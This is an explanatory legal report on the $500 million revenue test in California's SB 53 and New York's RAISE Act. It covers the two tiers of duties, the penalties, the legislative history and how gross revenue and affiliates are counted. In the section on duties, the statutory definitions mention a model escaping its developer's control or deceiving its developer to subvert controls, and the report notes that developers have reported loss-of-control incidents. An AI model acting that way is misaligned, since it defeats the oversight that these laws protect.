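# The $500 million revenue test in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

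## What do the two laws require, and what depends on being a "large" developer?

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a California law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. New York's counterpart is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). Both require companies that train such models to publish information about them and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Neither law sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release. Both impose their heaviest duties only on a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a very large model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

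The laws aim to get information from the companies that hold it. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how California is putting SB 53 into practice, describes how lawmakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, but makes them disclose the evidence behind those practices and gives public bodies a way to check. California's legislature also wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", so the act has two tiers. The quotation comes from the act's opening findings, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

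Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced most of the original text with California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Descriptions of the RAISE Act from before March 2026 are therefore unreliable. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a comparison by the law firm Cooley, lists what the amendment removed, including a yearly outside audit and a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

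In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. New York splits the work between its Department of Financial Services and its Attorney General. Within the department, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) receives reports and registrations and can write rules. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), DIGIT opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November 2026. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced that a new unit, ASSET, would lead enforcement of the act.

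Both laws could still change. President Donald Trump's 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws but does not itself override them, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains. The Great American AI Act, a proposal in Congress, would override them, but it was still a discussion draft in mid-November 2026, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). California may also tighten its own law. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises recommendations the state published that month for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, mandatory independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns. The legislature has not enacted these recommendations.

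### The two-step test

The first step is to measure the computing power used to train the model. A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 basic arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model can therefore start below the threshold and cross it during later training, a possibility that Cooley raises for companies that modify existing models.

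A frontier developer is a person, in practice a company, that has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. The definition also covers a developer that intends to use the amount of computing power that defines a frontier model, so a company can become a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run, well before it releases anything. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* that companies that only use, license, host or build on somebody else's model are not frontier developers, however big they are.

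Revenue matters only at the second step. SB 53 § 22757.11(j) and RAISE § 1420(10) use the same words to define a large frontier developer as one that, "together with its affiliates", had "annual gross revenues" of more than $500 million "in the preceding calendar year". An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. Neither statute defines "control" or "gross revenues".

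A retailer that takes in $50 billion a year and uses AI in every shop, but has never trained a frontier model, is not a frontier developer, so its revenue is irrelevant. A laboratory that has trained a frontier model and, together with its affiliates, took in $400 million in 2026 is a frontier developer in 2027, but not a large one. If they take in $600 million in 2027, the laboratory becomes a large frontier developer in 2028, even if it has not trained anything new.

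The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which amends the RAISE Act, limits the law to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State (§ 1425). It also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, and Empire AI, a public-private research consortium (§ 1426). SB 53 has no academic exemption and no express territorial limit, though Cooley points out that California courts generally presume that a state law does not apply to conduct outside the state.

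### What each tier owes

The duties depend largely on two definitions that the laws share. One is catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

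With one exception, an event counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), or loss of control of a model, if any of these results in death or injury. The exception is when a model deceives its own developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued in September, directed officials to advise on widening the definition to a range of loss-of-control incidents, including ones that large developers had recently reported.

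| Who owes it | Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Basic transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Every frontier developer | Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred |
| Every frontier developer | Warning to a suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
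| Every frontier developer | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management | Yes | Yes |
| Every frontier developer | No retaliation against safety staff who report dangers or violations | Yes | No such section |
| Large only | Frontier AI framework: write it, publish it, follow it, review it yearly | Yes | Yes |
| Large only | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments in the transparency report | Yes | Yes |
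| Large only | Summaries of assessments of risk from internal use of models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that DIGIT accepts |
| Large only | No materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework | Yes | Yes |
| Large only | Anonymous internal reporting channel for safety staff | Yes | No |
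| Large only | Disclosure statement with ownership details | No | Yes |
| Large only | Share of the regulator's costs | No | Yes |

The basic transparency report covers little and does not address danger. A frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A company that already publishes a model card, a descriptive document that commonly accompanies a release, can meet the requirement by including these items there. Only a large developer must also report what it found when it assessed the model for catastrophic risk, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to fulfil its framework.

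The main additional duty for large developers is to write a frontier AI framework describing how they handle ten matters. These include the thresholds at which the developer would consider a model's capabilities dangerous, the mitigations it applies, the security of unreleased model weights, its response to incidents and the risks from using its own models internally. The developer chooses the content, but both statutes require it to comply with what it wrote. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A smaller frontier developer may publish a framework voluntarily, but neither act requires it to write one or comply with it.

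A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before release, or never release it, and the public cannot see this use. Both acts require the basic transparency report only on deployment, which they define as making a model available to a third party. A smaller developer therefore has nothing to publish about a model it keeps in-house, and must report only if there is a serious safety incident. A large developer must send the state regular summaries of any assessment it makes of the catastrophic risk from internal use.

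For companies in both tiers, the sharpest difference between the states is the deadline for reporting an incident, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot postpone the deadline by putting off a formal finding. Either state may let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty through a federal standard that is at least as strict, once the state agency has designated one. The developer would still have to send New York copies of the reports.

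### Who can be fined

Both statutes impose duties on every frontier developer, but their main penalty sections name only large ones. Under SB 53 § 22757.15, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for any of four failures: not publishing or submitting a required document, making a prohibited false statement, not reporting an incident, or not complying with its own framework. RAISE § 1427 lists the same four failures, with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Before the amendment, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

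A smaller frontier developer can also commit three of those four failures. If the laboratory with $400 million in revenue discovered a critical safety incident and told nobody, it would break the law in both states, but neither penalty section would apply to it. If its revenue had been $600 million in the preceding year, it would face a penalty of up to $1 million in each state. The revenue test therefore determines who can be fined under these sections, as well as who owes the longer list of duties. Summaries of the laws tend to list the penalties without this limit. EconoTimes correctly reports that in New York the duty to report incidents covers all frontier developers, while the Attorney General's suits are against large ones.

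In New York, DIGIT can also charge a smaller penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, plus any unpaid share of its costs. Section 1428 applies this penalty to "any person" that develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. But only large frontier developers have to file the statement, so the natural reading is that the daily penalty applies only to them.

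### What remains against a smaller developer

The clearest remedy is in § 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, which SB 53 added. It forbids a frontier developer of any size to punish a covered employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also forbids contracts that prevent such reports. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the employer's action, the developer has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can order temporary relief, which stays in force during an appeal, and can make a losing developer pay the employee's legal fees.

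This suit is a strong remedy, but few employees can bring it. A covered employee is one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. Other staff have to rely on § 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. The suit also remedies only the retaliation against the employee, not the conduct the employee reported. If a safety engineer at the $400 million laboratory tells the Attorney General about the hidden incident, the laboratory is barred from firing the engineer for it, but the Attorney General still cannot seek a penalty under § 22757.15 for hiding the incident.

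Both acts also preserve whatever rights and remedies other laws provide. A person injured by a model could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, for example. An attorney general might also try to enforce the smaller developer's duties through a general statute against unlawful business practices, though neither act addresses whether that would work. New York offers less than California because its amendment removed the original act's whistleblower section and § 1427 disclaims any private right to sue over violations. DIGIT may add reporting requirements by rule, but the act gives it no express power to extend the Attorney General's penalties to developers below the revenue threshold.

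## Why did lawmakers choose revenue, and why $500 million?

Both states added the revenue test late. California's legislature added it to SB 53 in July 2025, about eleven weeks before Newsom signed the bill, and New York copied it in March 2026. Legislators said the test was meant to spare startups, but neither the committee analyses nor the hearing transcripts contain a reason for setting the line at $500 million.

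### The first tests: training cost and computing power

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 53 as the successor to his failed 2024 bill, SB 1047. That bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, regardless of the developer's revenue. It would have required far more than SB 53 does, including outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and it would have created a state board with the power to update the bill's scope by regulation.

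Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that such a law could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which reported in June 2025.

For the first half of 2025, SB 53 dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the transparency duties in July, after the working group had reported. The 8 July version defined large developers by computing power alone, covering anyone who had trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations.

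### Where the revenue test came from

The idea of a $100 million revenue line came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and would be regulated by the bill. Its *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, published on 7 July 2025, proposed a transparency law for the largest developers only. As examples of possible thresholds, it gave annual revenue on the order of $100 million and annual spending on the order of $1 billion on either research and development or capital. Anthropic described these as figures it had discussed internally, invited startups to comment on them and recommended reviewing the thresholds periodically.

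Nine days later, Wiener accepted an amendment that added a revenue condition to the compute test, requiring annual gross revenues of more than $100 million in the preceding calendar year. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for the 16 July hearing, cites Anthropic's proposal for the $100 million figure.

The committee adopted the revenue test from Anthropic's proposal but left out the spending test. As a result, a laboratory that trains models with investors' money and sells little does not count as a large developer under SB 53, however much it spends. Anthropic's example threshold would have covered that laboratory if it spent $1 billion a year on research. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) still recommends using both tests, covering developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion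 a year on AI research and development, if their models take more than 10^25 operations to train.

Committee staff gave two reasons for the amendment. The first was that computing power alone was an imperfect guide. The working group had concluded in its report that a compute threshold works best as a simple initial filter, to find developers that may deserve closer scrutiny. But the group also cautioned against generic thresholds based on the developer rather than the model, so its report gives only partial support to a revenue test.

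The second reason was to avoid unduly burdening smaller startups. "Our goal in this Bill is not to sweep up startups," Wiener told the committee, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the July hearing. But the bill had included a finding that the compute threshold already captured "only highly resourced developers", which the July amendments deleted.

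Wiener told the committee in writing that training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If so, a startup that the revenue test spares would be unusual, because it would have raised enough money to train one but not yet earned much from selling access to it.

### How $100 million became $500 million

The revenue threshold rose fivefold in about seven weeks. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill "as amended" on 29 August, and the Assembly amended the text on 2 September and again on 5 September. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the floor analysis of the 2 September version, already gives the threshold as $500 million, so the increase came before the larger rewrite of 5 September.

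| Version | Test for the main duties | Who could change the test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | A new state board, by regulation |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | Attorney General, by regulation from 2027 |
| SB 53, 17 July 2025 | More than 10^26 operations, and revenue above $100 million | Attorney General, by regulation from 2027 |
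| SB 53, 2 September 2025 | More than 10^26 operations, and revenue above $500 million | Attorney General, by regulation from 2027 |
| SB 53, 5 September 2025 | More than 10^26 operations, and revenue above $500 million including affiliates | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

The official explanation stayed the same when the threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million. In July, staff wrote that the amendment added the $100 million threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The September floor analysis repeats that sentence almost word for word with the new figure.

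The Assembly had changed the bill so much that it went back to the privacy committee for a second hearing on 11 September. The staff analysis for that hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), comes closest to explaining the increase. It lists the higher revenue figure among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Other changes included dropping the independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The analysis does not identify who wanted a higher revenue figure.

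In the objections that staff reproduced, no group asked for a higher revenue threshold. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it, and they wanted its scope to depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. Raising the threshold does not address that objection, because it leaves out more of the small developers whose models these groups thought could be dangerous. The Chamber of Progress, another technology association, opposed the bill outright. In its letter in the floor analysis, it attacked an "arbitrary" $100 million threshold for computing costs, although the bill by then tested revenue.

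The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Labour unions, civil society organisations, AI safety groups and Anthropic supported it. Anthropic argued in its letter of support that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. Google, Meta and OpenAI do not appear on the committee's lists of supporters and opponents. When Assemblymember Diane Dixon asked why the large platforms had taken no position, Wiener said he could not speak for them.

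The $500 million figure most likely came from bargaining with the governor's office and industry. Wiener had told the committee in July that, after the veto of SB 1047, he needed to make sure the administration was on board. At the September hearing, Adam Billen of Encode attributed the final round of amendments to negotiations with the administration and other stakeholders (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Neither man said who had proposed the new number or what calculation, if any, it was based on.

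Wiener defended the threshold in general terms. He told the September hearing that companies with at least $500 million in revenue are typically the ones deploying these massive models. He did not want to place the same obligations on startups as on "say a Google or a Meta or an OpenAI". Dixon objected that dangerous actors might earn less than $500 million and stay "under the radar". Wiener answered that the bill had to strike a balance because startups lack the resources of large companies. His argument supports a threshold far below Google's revenue, but it would support $200 million or $1 billion equally well.

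The committee passed the bill 12 to 1. The Assembly then passed it 59 to 7, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes 29 to 8.

### What else changed in September

The amendments of 5 September partly made up for the higher revenue threshold by creating the lower tier. Under the July version, a developer below that version's revenue threshold had no transparency duties, however large its model. The final act gives every frontier developer at least the short list of duties described earlier. A laboratory with $300 million in revenue would have had the full set of duties under the July version but has only the short list under the final act. A laboratory with $50 million went from no transparency duties to the short list.

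The final text raised the revenue threshold but also broadened the test by counting the revenue of a developer "together with its affiliates." The July amendment had counted only the revenue of "the person" who trained the model, so a subsidiary with few sales of its own could have stayed below $100 million while its parent earned billions.

The amendments also made the figure harder to change. Under the July version, the Attorney General would have updated the definition of a large developer by regulation from 2027, though covering anyone other than well-resourced developers at the frontier would have required a new law. The final act instead requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions each year and recommend to the legislature whether to update them. The department can recommend replacing revenue with another measure, such as a model's capabilities, but changing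 the $500 million figure requires another bill. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027.

### New York's original test

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models. SB 1047 had applied its $100 million test to the cost of a single model.

The original RAISE Act also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can reproduce much of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost, so the act set a much lower threshold for these models, $5 million in computing costs. The amended act uses California's definition of a frontier model, which has no separate threshold for distillation, so a distilled model now counts as a frontier model only if its training used more than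 10^26 operations, the same threshold as for any other model.

When Hochul announced in December 2025 that she had signed the act, she said it built on California's framework and created a common benchmark among the leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind. This is a reason to use the same test as California, whatever that test is. A shared test also lets developers work out their revenue once and apply the answer in both states. But these reasons don't support $500 million over any other figure, and New York's choice of it is not evidence that a second legislature examined the figure and found it right.

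### What each measure tracks

Computing power measures the scale of training, so a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations exceeds the threshold whether the chips were expensive or cheap. But developers keep learning to get more capability from less computing, so the threshold might miss a dangerous future model trained at a smaller scale.

Training cost measures scale in dollars. It also shows that the developer could obtain a large sum from customers or investors. But the same training run becomes cheaper as chips improve, so a fixed dollar threshold gradually exempts larger models. Someone also has to set a price for computing power that a company supplies to itself.

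Revenue measures a developer's business rather than how dangerous its models are. A company with high revenue can more easily pay for safety staff, lawyers and reports, and the committee and Wiener defended the test on that ground. Revenue is also a rough sign of how widely a developer's AI is used, since a developer that sells a lot of AI probably has many users. That link is weak for a conglomerate, whose revenue may come from advertising or cars.

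Revenue does have an advantage in timing. The July version of SB 53 directed the Attorney General to favour tests that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that a developer can apply before it starts training. The preceding year's revenue is already fixed when a new year begins, while the final cost of a training run is not known until the run ends. But revenue can fall, so a developer can drop back below the threshold. Total spending on training, by contrast, only goes up, so a developer that had crossed New York's original threshold would have stayed above it.

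The choice of measure changes how New York's law treats the laboratory in the earlier example, which has $400 million in annual revenue. If it has spent $250 million on computing power to train frontier models, it would have been a large developer under the 2025 test. Under the 2026 test it is a smaller frontier developer, so neither the heavier duties nor the act's main penalty section applies to it.

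## How is annual gross revenue counted?

Neither statute defines "gross revenues" or names an accounting standard for counting them. Neither limits the count to AI sales or to sales within the state, and neither adjusts the $500 million threshold for inflation. These gaps don't affect a company with sales of $50 million or $50 billion, but for a developer with sales between about $400 million and $600 million, the method of counting may decide whether it qualifies as large.

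### What the wording settles

Revenue from anywhere in the world almost certainly counts. In the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, the territorial limit applies to models and does not mention revenue. Lawmakers could easily have written a similar limit for revenue but did not.

Revenue from every line of business counts too. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post from shortly before the California bill passed, points out that the test uses company-wide revenue and cites an estimate that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024. Nearly all of them are firms such as banks, hospital systems and retailers that have never trained a frontier model. But if a bank with $2 billion in revenue trained one, it would be a large frontier developer before it had sold any AI. That result fits the purpose of the test, because § 22757.14 directs California's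 Department of Technology, in its annual review of the definition, to keep it aimed at "well-resourced frontier developers" (AGORA's copy of the act), and the bank is well-resourced wherever its money comes from. Anthropic's 2026 proposal also shows that a test limited to AI revenue would have been easy to write.

"Gross" means before expenses. A developer that sells $550 million of services and spends $3 billion has gross revenues of $550 million, so it exceeds the $500 million threshold even though it loses money. California's sales-tax law uses "gross" in the same way. The California Department of Tax and Fee Administration's *Business Taxes Law Guide* (2026) reproduces a definition of gross receipts that generally doesn't let a retailer deduct the cost of the goods it sold.

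Money a company raises from investors, whether by selling shares or borrowing, is not revenue because the company hasn't earned it from customers. Financial accounts exclude it from revenue. California's corporate-tax definition of gross receipts, in § 25120(f)(2) of the Revenue and Taxation Code (reproduced by FindLaw), likewise excludes loan principal, proceeds from issuing the taxpayer's own stock and contributions to capital.

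### What the wording leaves open

Many developers sell access to their models through cloud companies. Suppose customers spend $600 million in a year on a developer's models through a cloud platform, and the platform keeps 20%. If the developer is the seller, its revenue is the full $600 million, and the platform's $120 million is an expense. If the platform buys access and resells it, the developer's revenue is only the $480 million it receives. The developer therefore exceeds the $500 million threshold only if it is the seller, even though customers pay the same amount and the platform keeps the same share in both cases.

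Accountants ask which company controls the service before the customer gets it. That company records the full price as revenue, while an agent records only its fee. Signs of control include being responsible to the customer for providing the service and setting the price.

California case law supports the same reading. In *City of Los Angeles v. Clinton Merchandising Corporation* (1962), a company ran the finances of a group of menswear shops. It collected the shops' takings, paid their bills and kept a fee of 5% to 6% of their sales. Los Angeles taxed the company on all the money it collected. The city's ordinance defined gross receipts very broadly and barred deductions for "any other expense whatsoever", but the Supreme Court of California held that only the fee counted, because gross receipts did not include money "held for the account of another". If even that definition left out money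 an agent collects for others, the undefined phrase "gross revenues" probably does too.

The company lost on another part of the tax, which covered clothes it had bought with its own money, taken title to and passed on to the shops at cost. The court treated these transfers as wholesale sales and let the city tax the full amount, even though the company made no profit on them and called the payments "repayment of advances". By the same reasoning, a developer could not reduce its revenue just by having its contract call a reseller an agent, or an agent a reseller, because a court would look at who actually sold what to whom. However, *Clinton* interpreted a city tax ordinance, so it is an analogy for SB 53 and does not bind a court applying that act, still less a court in New York.

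The same reasoning helps with revenue-sharing agreements. Suppose a developer makes $550 million in direct sales and owes a partner a fifth of that, or $110 million. If the developer sells its own service and then pays the partner for past support or technology, the payment is an expense and the developer's gross revenues remain $550 million. If it sells a joint product and collects the partner's share on the partner's behalf, there is a reasonable argument that its revenue is $440 million.

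Whether computing credits, which entitle the holder to use a cloud company's chips, count as revenue depends on what the developer gives in return. The tax definition counts money plus "the fair market value of other property or services received", so credits received for a model licence would count, but credits received for shares are investment and do not count. If a deal exchanges credits for both a licence and shares, someone has to divide the credits between the two. Someone also has to value the credits, since those with a list price of $100 million may be worth $60 million to a developer that normally gets a large discount.

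It is less certain whether grants count as revenue. If a government agency pays a laboratory to test a system, the payment is for a service, so it appears to be revenue. If the agency supports the laboratory's research and gets nothing in return, the money falls outside the tax definition, which covers payments for property, services, and the use of property or capital. But American nonprofits ordinarily report grants and donations as revenue in their accounts. A nonprofit laboratory with $100 million in sales and $450 million in donations would therefore be above the $500 million threshold if a court followed its accounts, but below it if the court followed the tax definition.

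Interest could matter to a laboratory that has raised a lot of money and not yet spent it, since $10 billion in reserves earns $400 million a year at 4%. A technology company's accounts normally show this interest as other income, separate from revenue. The tax definition includes interest in general but excludes amounts from transactions in financial assets that a company manages to meet its cash needs. This exclusion appears to cover most of a laboratory's reserves, so interest on them is probably not part of gross revenues, though a lender's interest on its loans would be.

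Annual revenue also depends on when a payment is counted. If a customer pays $120 million on 1 December for a year's access, the developer receives the full sum in that calendar year but provides only one month of service. Standard accounts would record about $10 million as revenue in December and the rest in the following year. The word "revenues" supports that treatment. The case for counting the full $120 million at once would be stronger if lawmakers had written "receipts".

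### How California's privacy and climate laws deal with revenue

California's Consumer Privacy Act and two of its climate-disclosure laws, SB 253 and SB 261, used revenue thresholds before SB 53 did. Those statutes also left revenue undefined.

| Law | Revenue threshold | Period | What counts | Inflation adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | $500 million | Preceding calendar year | Undefined | No |
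| Consumer Privacy Act | Originally $25 million | Preceding calendar year | Undefined | Yes |
| SB 253 (greenhouse gas emissions) | $1 billion | Lesser of the two previous fiscal years | Gross receipts, as in the tax code | No |
| SB 261 (climate-related financial risk) | $500 million | Lesser of the two previous fiscal years | Gross receipts, as in the tax code | No |

The privacy law's test, in § 1798.140 of the Civil Code, is worded almost exactly like SB 53's. It covers a business that, as of 1 January, "had annual gross revenues" above the threshold "in the preceding calendar year". It doesn't define gross revenues either, so it doesn't help a court decide how to treat a reseller's commission. The legislature indexed the privacy law's threshold to inflation, and an adjustment raised it to $26.625 million in January 2025, but SB 53's stays at $500 million until the legislature changes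 it. With inflation at 3% a year, $500 million in 2035 would be worth about $370 million in 2025 money, so the test would gradually reach smaller companies.

The California Air Resources Board, the state's air-quality regulator, supplied the missing definition for the climate laws. The July 2026 text of its regulation, *California Climate Disclosures* (2026), gives "revenue" the same meaning as gross receipts in § 25120(f)(2), the tax definition described above. The regulation took effect on 12 October 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026). On 9 November, a federal appeals court ruled that SB 261 and part of SB 253 probably violate the First Amendment, but it let SB 253's core emissions reporting go ahead, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The ruling concerned compelled speech and did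 not depend on the Board's definition of revenue.

The Board proposed the gross-receipts definition at its first public workshop, moved away from it and then returned to it, according to the law firm Goodwin in *California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). The Board favored this definition because many companies already calculate gross receipts for their California tax returns, where officials can check the figure on a specific line. Goodwin also warns that gross receipts differ from the revenue in a company's accounts, so companies have to convert one into the other.

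### How far could a court borrow from these laws?

A court deciding an SB 53 case could treat the climate regulation as evidence of what "revenue" can sensibly mean in a California disclosure law. The tax definition is detailed, and companies already use it. It also fits SB 53's instructions for the yearly review, which favor simple tests that outsiders can verify.

But the court would have good reasons not to adopt the whole definition. The legislature wrote § 25120 for the tax provisions that divide a company's income among the states where it operates, and the Board adopted it only for the climate regulation. SB 53 refers to "gross revenues", not "gross receipts". The climate rule also uses the lesser of two fiscal years' revenue, which contradicts SB 53's use of a single calendar year.

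The choice could change the result for a developer that sells a large asset. Suppose it has $400 million in ordinary sales and sells a data centre for $200 million. Its accounts would normally exclude the sale price from revenue and record only the gain or loss. The tax definition counts the gross amount from a sale of business property without subtracting the property's cost, which could bring the total to $600 million.

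A court would most likely start with the ordinary business meaning of revenue, as a company would report it in its financial statements. Under that meaning, the data centre's price does not count as revenue and the developer is not large. Compliance advice already leans this way. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a guide for developers, recommends checking "consolidated gross revenue", and consolidation is a financial accounting term that the act does not use. The court would then use the tax definition mainly as support where it agrees with the accounts, such as on the exclusion of investment.

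A regulator could remove some of this doubt in New York but probably not in California. SB 53 gives no agency an express power to define revenue. The RAISE Act authorises DIGIT to make rules implementing the act (§ 1429) and to decide what information large developers must put in their disclosure statements (§ 1428). DIGIT could therefore specify an accounting standard or explain how to treat resellers, but it is unclear whether it has. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), an account of the registration portal's opening, repeats the statutory test for who must register and gives no method for counting revenue.

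### The measuring year

A developer's status in any year depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year (the "measuring year"). AI companies often announce run-rate revenue instead, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a company that is growing quickly, run-rate revenue can be much higher than revenue in the measuring year.

Suppose a frontier developer earns $10 million in January 2026 and its revenue grows by 20% a month for the rest of the year. Its revenue for 2026, in millions of dollars, is

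10 × (1.2^12 − 1) / 0.2 ≈ 396.

In December it earns $10 million × 1.2^11, or about $74.3 million, which gives an annual run-rate of about $892 million. If growth then stops, it earns $74.3 million in every month of 2027.

| Month | Revenue in the month | Run-rate | Calendar-year total so far | Large frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $10 million | $120 million | $10 million | No |
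| September 2026 | $43 million | $516 million | $208 million | No |
| December 2026 | $74 million | $892 million | $396 million | No |
| July 2027 | $74 million | $892 million | $520 million | No |
| January 2028 | $74 million | $892 million | $74 million | Yes |

The run-rate passes $500 million in September 2026, but the developer does not become large until 1 January 2028. Throughout 2027 it has only the shorter list of duties. If revenue had grown slightly faster, at 25% a month, it would have totaled about $542 million in 2026, and the developer would have become large a year earlier.

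A new company's revenue is not scaled up to a full year if its first year is short. If it starts selling in October and takes in $200 million by the end of December, its revenue for that calendar year is $200 million, not the $800 million that a full year at the same pace would bring.

The words "calendar year" also matter to a company whose financial year ends in, for example, June. It cannot use its annual accounts, because half of the period they cover falls in a different calendar year, so it has to add up the right months or quarters. A company whose financial quarters end in January, April, July and October will need monthly figures, because its quarters do not line up with the calendar year.

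Neither statute gives a developer a grace period once it qualifies as large. Its new status begins on 1 January, and from that day it must have a published frontier AI framework. In New York, § 1428 also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer in the example would have had months of warning, since its 2027 revenue passed $500 million in July. A developer that ends December at about $499 million or $501 million might not know whether it qualifies until it closes its books weeks later, when it may already be in breach. New York's first deadline raises the same problem, because large developers must register by 1 January 2027, but the revenue that decides whether they are large includes sales made on 31 December 2026.

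A developer can also stop being large. The laboratory that earned $600 million in 2027 is large in 2028, but if its revenue falls to $480 million in 2028, it stops being large on 1 January 2029. From then on it has only a smaller frontier developer's duties, even if it is still running the same models. The statutes do not address whether an attorney general could sue in 2029 over a failure in 2028. The better reading is that one could, because the laboratory was large when it broke the law.

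The climate rule's two-year test would smooth out such swings. A company with revenue of $300 million, then $600 million, then $300 million would never exceed a $500 million threshold under that test, because the lower revenue in any two consecutive years is $300 million. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a frontier developer with the same revenue would count as large only in the year after its revenue peaked.

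## Whose revenue is added to the developer's own?

A laboratory with almost no revenue can be a large frontier developer, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act both add its affiliates' revenue to its own. Affiliation depends on control, but neither act defines control, so a laboratory with a powerful minority investor may not know whether that investor's revenue counts.

### Parents, subsidiaries and sister companies

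The test adds the revenue of the developer's parent company, whoever controls the parent, and the developer's subsidiaries. It also adds the revenue of other companies under the same controller. For example, if a holding company owns an AI laboratory and a supermarket chain, the supermarkets' sales count towards the laboratory's $500 million, even if the two have never done business together.

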